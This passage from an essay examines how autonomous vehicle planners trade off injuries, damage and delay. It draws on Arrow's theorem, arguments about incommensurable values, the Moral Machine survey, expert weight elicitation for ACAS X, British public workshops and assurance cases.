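The proof is short for two objectives, such as injuries and delay. Suppose trajectory K is safer than trajectory L, L is quicker, and the rule ranks K above L. The rule uses only rankings, so it can't account for how much safer or quicker either one is. By independence, it must rank K above L whenever K is safer and L is quicker, whether they differ by ten injuries or a hundredth of one.

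Now suppose that the order from safest to most dangerous is K, L, M, and the order from quickest to slowest is L, M, K. The rule puts K ahead of L, as before, and L ahead of M because L is better on both objectives. It therefore puts K ahead of M, although M is quicker, so safety determines the order of a second pair. Similar steps extend this to every pair. If the rule had put L ahead of K at the start, delay would have become the dictator instead. A tie between K and L doesn't avoid a dictator. L is still ahead of M, so K is too. Safety then determines the order of one pair and therefore of every pair, including K and L, which contradicts the tie.

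Rules without a dictator have other faults. One such rule selects, from any two trajectories, the one that is better on most objectives. If the trajectories rank K, L, M from best to worst on injuries, L, M, K on damage, and M, K, L on delay, then K beats L, L beats M, and M beats K, so none is best.

The Borda count, an old voting method, instead gives each option points for its rank on each objective. With five options, first place earns five points and last place earns one. Among the shuttle's options, A wins with 11 points and B (pass slowly) comes second with 10. If the list also included two options that nobody would choose, causing seven and eight injuries per million encounters and more damage and delay than any other, they would push A further down the injury ranking. B would then win with 16 points to A's 15, and the shuttle would slow down.

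### Choosing a dictator or an exchange rate

A strict priority ordering makes the top objective a dictator but meets the other three conditions. The lower objectives only break ties. Okasha considers this solution for an empiricist who always prefers the theory that fits the data best, and finds two problems with it. The empiricist still has to order the remaining criteria, and real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly may be fitting the errors. A planner that puts expected injuries first also has the second problem, because its injury figures are estimates.

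Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses more than rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the economist Amartya Sen found that measuring how strongly each voter prefers one option to another doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between voters. If objectives take the place of voters, precise measurements of injuries and delay are not enough without a way to compare them.

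If the designer adds each option's injuries per million encounters to its delay, without weights, and picks the lower total, the choice depends on the unit of delay. In seconds, passing at speed (A) scores 10 and waiting (C) scores 31, so the shuttle passes at speed. In minutes, A still scores 10 but C scores 1.5, so the shuttle waits. To get a stable answer, the designer has to set an exchange rate, which is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one injury.

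Okasha points out a subtler way to avoid the problem for quantities that have a natural zero and can't be negative. The rule can compare percentage differences, for example by multiplying injuries by delay and choosing the lowest product. Changing the units then doesn't change the choice. But the product still contains an exchange rate, because doubling the injuries cancels halving the delay. It also gives a bad answer here, since passing at speed causes no delay and so scores zero however many people it injures.

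Another option is to grade each trajectory as good, acceptable or poor on each objective and rank the trajectories by their median grade. This can meet all of Arrow's conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a closely related theorem applies if voters may have very different thresholds for the same grade. Setting a shared standard for the shuttle would mean deciding whether six injuries per million encounters are as acceptable as a 16-second delay.

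All these escapes leave the choice of rule open. Okasha writes that once objectives are comparable, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, and the conditions don't select one. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held this view, and thought that two scientists could agree on what makes a good theory, weigh the criteria differently, and both be rational. In *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, Arrow and Raynaud (1986) reached a compatible conclusion about industrial decisions with many criteria. Even within their axioms, they found some room for "subjective choice and conscious value decisions". They wanted a method rigid enough to keep out personal bias but flexible enough to allow intuition.

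*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) notes that whether Arrow's theorem applies to criteria at all is still in dispute. *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) holds that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the condition of unrestricted domain. She argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral reasons doesn't need to handle every possible ranking.

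Hurley's objection works against applying the theorem to a single decision, but it is weaker for a planner, whose designers must fix a rule before they know which trajectories it will rank. The theorem shows that engineers can't avoid comparing objectives by discarding their measurements and keeping only rankings. It doesn't show that their task is impossible, because they usually have measurements as well as rankings.

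### Options that resist comparison

A weighted sum requires an exchange rate between objectives that can be found, or at least chosen. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better and the two aren't equally good.

The main argument that some conflicts require a value judgement uses small improvements. Suppose a grid operator expecting a windy night can either cut the power to a town, which will endanger some residents who need medical equipment at home, or leave it on and accept a small chance of a fire that destroys an ancient forest. Someone who knows all the facts might judge that neither choice is better. Restoring the power a minute earlier would slightly improve the first option. If the options had been equal, that minute would make cutting the power the better choice. Most people would deny that one minute settles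 the matter, so the options can't have been equal.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) answers the objection that one option really is better and we just don't know which, using a case in which such ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The argument is convincing for drinks but less so for forests and patients, where further thought often changes people's minds.

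Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on judging particular cases. It compares two very different careers, the first of which is better than the second if its salary is high enough and worse if its salary is low enough. Chang assumes that a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one. Then at some salary in between, the first career is neither better nor worse. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first one better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A difference of one dollar would then turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equally good either.

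Most philosophers who accept such arguments conclude that the options can't be compared. Chang thinks that they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, although neither of the two is more creative and they aren't equally creative.

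Critics reply that these cases are only vague. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet removing enough does, because "bald" has borderline cases. "Better" may have them too, in which case it is neither true nor false that cutting the power is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't be used to tell incomparable options from this kind of indeterminacy. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the series of sculptors works only because "comparable with" is vague. Chang expected the objection and maintains that her cases aren't borderline.

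The vagueness reply seems stronger, since both arguments rely on steps too small to notice, and everyone already accepts that ordinary words are vague. But the dispute matters less to a designer than to a philosopher. If "better" is vague, somebody has to set a cutoff, as legislators do with a speed limit, and if the options are on a par, somebody has to commit to one of them. The outcomes don't determine the choice in either case. A planner that gives each trajectory a single score can hide this problem, because it ranks every pair of trajectories whether or not anyone has a reason for the ranking.

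Rulebooks allow a designer to leave two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues describe this as leaving the implementation free to settle "the details of the behavior that we do not care about". That explanation fits small differences in path, but rules may also be unranked because people cared a great deal and couldn't decide. A rulebook should record why the rules were left unranked.

Operators also need to be consistent about choices of this kind. Suppose a fleet operator considers neither of two driving policies, P and Q, better than the other. It switches from P to Q in spring, to a slightly worse version of P in summer, and to a slightly worse version of Q in autumn. Each switch looked acceptable, yet the operator ends up with a worse policy than the one it adopted in spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the same problem for someone changing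 careers. According to the philosopher John Broome, choosing Q over P also means choosing Q over anything worse than P, so a person should stick to that choice or openly repudiate it. For an operator, that means keeping a record of the decision and checking each software update against it.

### Do drivers already reveal the answer?

Human drivers trade speed against danger every day, and software can learn from millions of their trips. The data include situations that no designer would have thought of, and they reflect context better than a fixed formula does, for example when a driver edges around a stopped van. Other road users can also predict a car more easily if it drives as people do. If there is a right trade-off between speed and danger, it seems reasonable to look for it in how people drive.

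As with Waymo's records, we can infer what drivers value from a movement only if we know how dangerous they thought it was. Goodall describes a study from the early 2000s in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cars with sensors. When a driver approached a queue at high speed and swerved safely into an empty turn lane, the sensor data often looked just like data from a near crash. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to watch video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. We can learn even less about values from actual crashes, because drivers have almost no time to think and little experience of their cars at the limits of handling.

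Designers would also have to decide which drivers to copy. Five human drivers passed the stopped school bus in Austin, and anyone who removes such drivers from the training data has judged them wrong. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist saves time, while the cyclist faces most of the danger. The data therefore reflect how much drivers care about cyclists' safety, which may be less than cyclists would want or less than is fair.

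### Would prices or the law settle it?

Market prices arguably come closer to including everyone, since they reflect what millions of people will give up to get something. Repair bills give a price for damage, wages for time, and the value of a statistical life for small risks of death. Using these figures would also stop each company from inventing its own.

How much people would pay to avoid a risk depends on how much money they have, and the outcome also depends on who has to pay whom. Suppose a cyclist with a low income would pay at most 10 cents to avoid the extra risk of an autonomous shuttle passing her at speed, but would demand at least $5 to accept that risk. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, waiting 30 seconds behind her costs the passenger about 17 cents. If the cyclist has to pay the passenger to wait, she won't offer enough, and the shuttle passes. If the passenger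 has to pay the cyclist to accept the risk, the shuttle waits. Prices can't be used to choose between these arrangements, because the choice depends on whether cyclists are entitled to a safe road.

Legislatures can settle such conflicts by law, and they have an authority to do so that engineers lack. Where the law is definite, a designer can follow it. For example, a car must wait for a school bus with its stop arm out, however many people the wait delays. But that rule is still a value judgement, which the legislature has made on everyone's behalf. Officials drafting new rules, such as Britain's safety principles, can't consult the law to decide what those rules should be.

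The law also leaves many choices open. In 2014, Goodall found that none of the US laws on automated vehicles covered how a computer should behave just before a crash. Newer laws elsewhere do, but they rely on words such as "unreasonable" and "disproportionate", so a company can obey all of them and still choose among many ways to pass a cyclist.

### Would better technology remove the conflict?

Better technology has already removed some conflicts for robots in crowds and, in aviation, ACAS X has removed one between preventing collisions and limiting alerts. Further progress might make cars so safe and quick that no trade-offs remain.

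But the risk won't fall to zero, as the car boxed in at a traffic light showed. Goodall also cites the roboticists Fraichard and Asama, who defined an inevitable collision state as one from which every possible path leads to a collision. A robot can check that its plans avoid such states, but Fraichard and Asama acknowledged that this can't guarantee safety around unpredictable drivers, pedestrians and animals.

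A second problem would remain even if crashes became very rare. Suppose a new sensor halves the shuttle's injuries under every option, so that passing at speed causes 5 per million encounters and waiting causes 0.5. Waiting still takes 30 seconds but now avoids 4.5 injuries per million encounters instead of 9, so the delay per injury avoided doubles from 926 hours to 1,852. An operator who accepts up to 1,500 hours of delay to avoid one injury, leaving property damage aside, would have waited before the improvement but will now pass at speed. Even though every option has become safer, injuries rise from 1 to 5 per million encounters.

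A person who values time that highly might find this acceptable, since the passengers gain more than 8,000 hours, but a cyclist probably wouldn't. Somebody has to decide whether to use the gains from better technology for safety or for speed.

### Are such conflicts too rare to matter?

The last objection is that engineers should focus on avoiding collisions instead of debating dilemmas. A car almost never has to choose whom to hit, and Waymo's record suggests that avoiding collisions protects both people and property. An hour spent improving the detection of children may well prevent more harm than an hour of debate.

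That is a strong argument against concentrating on unavoidable crashes, and some philosophers agree with it. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argued that the ethics of automated vehicles should pay more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing or turning across traffic, partly because they happen on such a large scale. Goodall's example of a car that moves away from a truck, and so towards a smaller car, is another mundane situation. Most of these situations don't end in a crash, but each time the software shifts a little risk from one person to another.

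Small risks add up over a fleet. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. If they had met a cyclist on a narrow street once every 20 miles, they would have had 10 million such encounters. At the shuttle's made-up injury rates, always passing at speed would cause about 100 serious injuries and always waiting would cause about 10. The risk in a single encounter differs by only nine in a million, so no passenger would recognise it as a moral dilemma. Across the fleet, however, the company's choice of rule would change the total by about 90 serious injuries.

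## Who should make the value judgement, and by what method?

The companies that build automated vehicles now make most of these judgements, within legal limits. Vehicle owners and passengers, regulators, or the wider public could make them instead. Researchers have tried several ways of asking people what they want, and the answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

### Engineers and other experts

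Engineers know which trade-offs are real and which a better planner would remove, and they can act quickly when a judgement turns out badly. But their company gains from quicker trips. Menon and Alexander add in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that the developer may take on nearly all the responsibility for a vehicle's driving decisions without being exposed to the danger those decisions create.

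Technical knowledge also doesn't settle moral questions. In interviews for *All things equal*, eight experts on automated vehicles held firmly that a car should avoid harming people outside it, because its occupant had accepted the risk of travelling. One applied this to children in the car too, arguing that their parents had accepted the risk for them. That may be right, but it is a claim about consent, and experts in sensors have no special authority on consent.

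If experts do make the judgement, asking them to compare designs works better than asking for weights, because people who can't say what weight they give each objective can often say which of two designs they prefer. Suppose the shuttle's operator, leaving property damage aside, prefers waiting behind the cyclist to passing at speed. She then values avoiding an injury at more than 926 hours of delay. If she also prefers waiting (1 injury per million encounters and 30 seconds) to a hypothetical option with 0.5 injuries and 48 seconds, she values it at less than 10,000 hours. Her two answers place the value between 926 and 10,000 hours without her having to name a number.

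Lepird, working with Michael Owen and Mykel Kochenderfer, developed a method of this kind for ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights. It then repeatedly asks the expert to compare the pair of designs expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and updates the distribution after each answer. In tests on a simulated expert whose weights Lepird had set, questions chosen this way recovered the weights faster than random questions did. When the simulated expert sometimes gave inconsistent answers, an older method that fits weights by linear programming did only slightly better than guessing.

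In a small trial on ACAS X, the designers began with weights of 0.990 on near collisions and 0.010 on alerts. The weights inferred from an expert's pairwise comparisons of designs were 0.508 and 0.492. The weights apply to performance relative to a target for each measure, so near-equal weights don't mean that one alert is as bad as one near collision. But the initial weights were far from what the expert wanted after seeing the results.

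The team then showed five designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration, a European air traffic research programme, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. The inferred weight on one of the twelve measures rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and the weight on another fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Later designs did better on the three measures these groups wanted improved. Lepird cautions that the second search started where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely anyway.

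The method recovers the preferences of whoever answers the questions. In aviation, the experts include pilots, who would die in the collisions they are weighing against needless alerts. A shuttle company's engineers do not face the cyclist's risk, so their preferences are a weaker guide to how much risk she should have to accept.

### A dial for the passenger

Drivers already decide how much risk to take, which is an argument for leaving the choice with owners or passengers. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, a review, includes the best-known proposal of this kind, by Contissa and colleagues. Their "ethical knob" would let the user choose a setting between altruistic and egoistic, with an impartial setting in the middle. In a simple version, the car would minimise

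k × (risk to passengers) + (1 − k) × (risk to everyone else)

with k set by the user. At k = 0.5 everyone's risk counts equally. At k = 0.9 the car would add up to nine units of risk to other people in order to spare its passengers one.

When the passenger sets the dial, people outside the car bear much of the result. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) studied how people might use such a choice in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with notes. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved.

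The participants didn't want such a car for themselves. When asked to imagine riding with a family member, they gave a median likelihood of 19 out of 100 of buying a car that would sacrifice them both for the greater good, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. This is a social dilemma because people want other people's cars to minimise deaths but want their own to protect them. If everyone buys a car that puts its passengers first, everyone is in more danger when walking or cycling.

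A law requiring one setting for everybody could remove the temptation, but the participants disapproved of enforcing self-sacrifice by law and said they would be less likely to buy a car regulated that way. The researchers warned that such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

That warning is weaker for robotaxis. Passengers on Waymo's more than 200 million miles had no way to look up the planner's priorities, and they rode anyway. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* takes the opposite view of how much dilemmas matter to customers. What people say about an imagined crash may not predict what they buy, though a real crash in which a car sacrificed its passenger could quickly change their choices.

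Some settings are harmless because the person who chooses them bears the consequences. For example, a passenger could ask for gentler cornering or a slower trip. Menon and Alexander note that developers might offer only the less aggressive driving styles, which limits the passenger's freedom somewhat. That limit seems reasonable where a more aggressive style would mean passing closer to a cyclist. The egoistic end of the knob would also be hard to reconcile with the EU rule that people outside the vehicle must not rank below passengers.

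### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable crashes, is by far the largest attempt to ask the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions collected from players in 233 countries and territories. In each of 13 scenarios, the player chooses between the outcome if the car stays on course and the outcome if it swerves. The scenarios vary nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

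The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so players chose the young about three times in four. Nearly 493,000 players also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion. None of these reversed any of the nine preferences.

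Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, notes that the three strongest preferences worldwide were not the three strongest everywhere. Players in the Eastern cluster cared more about sparing people who obeyed the law than about sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster favoured people of high status nearly as strongly as they favoured the young.

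Critics call the scenarios unrealistic. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* quotes Awad and colleagues' admission that the game treated both the characters' identities and their deaths as 100% certain. For someone designing a planner, the choice of factors is an even bigger limitation, because none of the nine is a probability, a delay or a repair bill. The forty million answers therefore can't be used to work out how much delay people would accept to prevent an injury.

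The game also forced players to favour one side. Bigman and Gray ran a study with fewer than 1,000 participants that let people choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. Much of the apparent support for ranking people by personal characteristics seems to have come from the lack of an option to treat them equally.

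*Machine Ethics* raises a deeper objection that applies even to a well-designed survey. It argues that ethics doesn't consist in imitating the majority, and that parents would be outraged if a school taught their children to do so. Awad and colleagues partly agree, writing that policymakers need not follow the preference for sparing the young, which conflicts with the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by age. But they warn officials who reject that preference to expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

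### Must the public decide?

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who had earlier criticised the Munich planner, defend a larger role for the public in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue that some crashes are unavoidable, and that a duty not to harm anyone can't settle what to do when every option harms someone. Moral theories give conflicting answers. Since these theories are also supposed to guide the people who live under them, they argue, those people's judgements should count.

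Paulo and Kirchmair adopt the method of Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane instead of programming the results of a poll. Researchers screen out preferences that reflect bias or a badly designed question. A policy then gains support the better it fits both the remaining public preferences and serious moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, the surveys conflict. A utilitarian would favour the young, who have more years ahead of them, while a Kantian would forbid the distinction. The tie-breaker is then the human right to equality, which rules out using age.

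Their most important finding, they suggest, is that most people want to protect the larger group. They cite a study by Bigman and Gray, which they read as showing that when people could choose equal treatment, 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks the two figures are reversed in the book. If he is right, the book loses a central piece of evidence. The answers may be ambiguous either way, because someone who wants to "treat people equally" might mean giving both groups the same chance, or counting each life once and saving the larger group.

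Hölzer mainly objects that the book includes philosophers and lawyers but no engineer. Current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and they can't always count the people in front of them. Physical limits also make children harder to detect, so some unequal treatment will remain whatever the public prefers. Policymakers have to decide how much is acceptable. He adds that the book sets probabilities aside when defending its thought experiments but treats them as important in its advice to regulators. The tie-breaker may also rule out some policies but leave several to choose from.

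Hölzer concludes that in a crash scenario a vehicle should brake by default and not swerve, because swerving involves road users whom the car may not have detected and whose reactions it can't predict. He cites a UN regulation on automated lane keeping that allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision in the vehicle's predicted path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and gives the views as his own.

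His default is sensible for most emergencies, but it isn't neutral, because it protects people in the next lane at some risk to those straight ahead. Somebody still has to decide how much safer a swerve must be before the car may try it. The default also comes too late for most of the trade-offs a planner makes. The Waymo car in Santa Monica braked for the child, but neither the default nor a survey about unavoidable crashes would have settled how fast it should have been going beforehand.

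### Asking about ordinary driving

Researchers have begun to study moral judgements about everyday traffic. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked professional ethicists and lay people to judge low-stakes scenes, presented as text or as simulations. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. Character affected the judgements most consistently. The 457 ethicists tended to agree even when they held different moral theories. Cecchini and colleagues take this as support for basing software on shared judgements.

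That is encouraging, but the scenes show either a collision or no collision, never a one-in-100,000 chance of one. People who agree about a careless driver can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable to save thirty seconds. It is also unclear what the finding about character means for a machine, though Cecchini and colleagues suggest that driving style might take the place of character.

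*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) sorts the reasons for a vehicle's behaviour by whom they concern, such as lawmakers, designers, occupants and other road users. Some of these reasons conflict, such as upholding legal standards where local habits are unsafe and adapting to the way people in the region drive. Such a list helps ensure that nobody's reasons are missing, but a designer would still have to weigh them.

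A survey could ask about risk directly if it used totals that people can picture. For the shuttle, it might ask whether a city should accept 83,000 hours of delay, or thirty seconds in each of ten million encounters, to cut serious injuries to cyclists and passengers from 100 to 10. Most people have never considered such a question, and they may know little about the risks they already live with. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that when DG Cities asked people how many were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, 92% guessed too low, and the average guess was less than half the official figure.

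### What 84 people in Britain wanted

Deliberation deals with that problem by giving people information and time to discuss it before they answer. Researchers held six workshops on the legal standard of the "careful and competent" driver for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The 84 participants came from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. They heard from an expert, saw casualty figures and worked through driving scenarios.

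The share of those surveyed who thought the standard a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, while opposition fell from 17.2% to 10.7%. Participants accepted the standard once they understood it as clearly better than average driving. The organisers had given them a chart that presented it that way, and acknowledged in their report that the comparison may have encouraged more support than the term alone would have. The figures therefore show support for a high standard more than for this particular wording. One participant thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, and others wanted a standard equal to the best 5%.

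The groups also differed in ways that matter for trade-offs. Most drivers thought that most people on the road already met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. Rural drivers wanted automated vehicles to cross road markings when necessary and to avoid frustrating others by being too cautious. Rural non-drivers wanted them to follow the Highway Code very closely, and non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to drive more slowly than people do. Each group had only 11 to 15 people, so these contrasts are only suggestive, but they are what one would expect if people give more weight to the harms and inconveniences that affect them. A panel made up mostly of drivers might well make these trade-offs differently from one made up mostly of pedestrians.

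Participants agreed much more about who should set the standard. They wanted the government to do it, and nobody proposed leaving it to the companies. When asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results.

The 2026 workshops were short for such a large subject. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* describes an earlier British exercise in 2018, in which more than 150 people in five places each attended three sessions, one of them a full day. The 2026 participants mostly described good behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and the findings don't include a figure for how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Organisers could put that question to them in another round.

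### What regulators add

A regulator can hold every company to the same judgement, which solves the social dilemma, and voters can remove the government responsible for it. But companies lobby regulators, and the rules so far rely on terms such as "unreasonable risk" that let the manufacturer decide how much of one value to give up for another. Britain's draft safety principles, which the workshops were meant to inform, don't rank their ten aims.

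In Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023), Nick Reed, who later helped to run the British workshops, proposed that communities deliberate about what they expect of automated vehicles and that regulators turn the result into "ethical goal functions" that guide the software. Engineers would then be responsible for meeting those goals.

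This arrangement looks better than leaving the decision to any one group. Cyclists and pedestrians get a say in the risks they face, a public body is accountable for the final figure, and engineers can object when a goal depends on something the sensors can't do. Its weak point is that officials could slip in their own judgements when they turn a workshop's conclusions into that figure.

### Publishing the judgement

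Anyone who makes such a judgement can write it down. For the shuttle, a useful record would give the ranking of objectives, the rates at which the planner trades some of them against each other, any caps on risk, and who chose these and why. It should also state the planner's risk estimates, since the planner's choices depend on them as well as on the value judgement.

Companies have reasons to resist disclosing these judgements, since a published price for an injury would look terrible in court and in the newspapers. Even in aviation, Lepird left out the names of the twelve measures so as not to put his sponsor's priorities "on public trial". That is understandable, but those priorities affect everyone who flies, and the public can't object to a judgement it hasn't seen. A company could show a regulator the full record and publish a summary, so that at least someone without a stake in the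 product could check the judgement.

### Testing how much the weights matter

Before people argue about a weight's exact value, engineers can test whether changing it affects the planner's choices. They could run the planner on 10,000 recorded scenes, halve and double each weight in turn, and list the scenes in which the chosen trajectory changes. If the trajectory stays the same in 9,900 scenes, people can concentrate on the other 100. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies similar reasoning to ground vehicle design, examining how far uncertainty about preferences makes the choice of design uncertain.

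For the shuttle, such a test would show that people need to debate the value assigned to avoiding an injury only for the longer road, where waiting takes thirty minutes. But no change of weights would lead to option B (pass slowly), so engineers should also vary caps and priorities.

### Assurance cases

Menon and Alexander use an assurance case to connect an ethical position to what the vehicle does. The case is built like the safety cases that manufacturers already write, but the developer would also state the ethical position, derive safety requirements from it, and argue that the vehicle meets them.

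For the shuttle, the position might be that no cyclist should face more than a two-in-a-million risk of serious injury each time a shuttle passes. The developer would turn that into limits on speed and clearance, then support the limits with injury data, simulations and records from the road. An auditor could challenge any step, for example by pointing out that the limits assume an adult cyclist when many riders on a particular street are children.

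A standard safety argument can hide this kind of choice. British law requires developers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, but Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet that test and still divide the risk differently. For example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which increases the danger from erratic driving. A developer that states its ethical position has to explain why it chose one balance over another.

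An assurance case can show that a vehicle follows the stated position, but not that the position is right. Menon and Alexander deliberately leave the choice of principles open, requiring only that they respect human rights law. The evidence also goes out of date. A change in prediction alone triggered Waymo's first school-bus violations, so a developer would have to recheck the argument after every software update, even one that leaves the weights unchanged.
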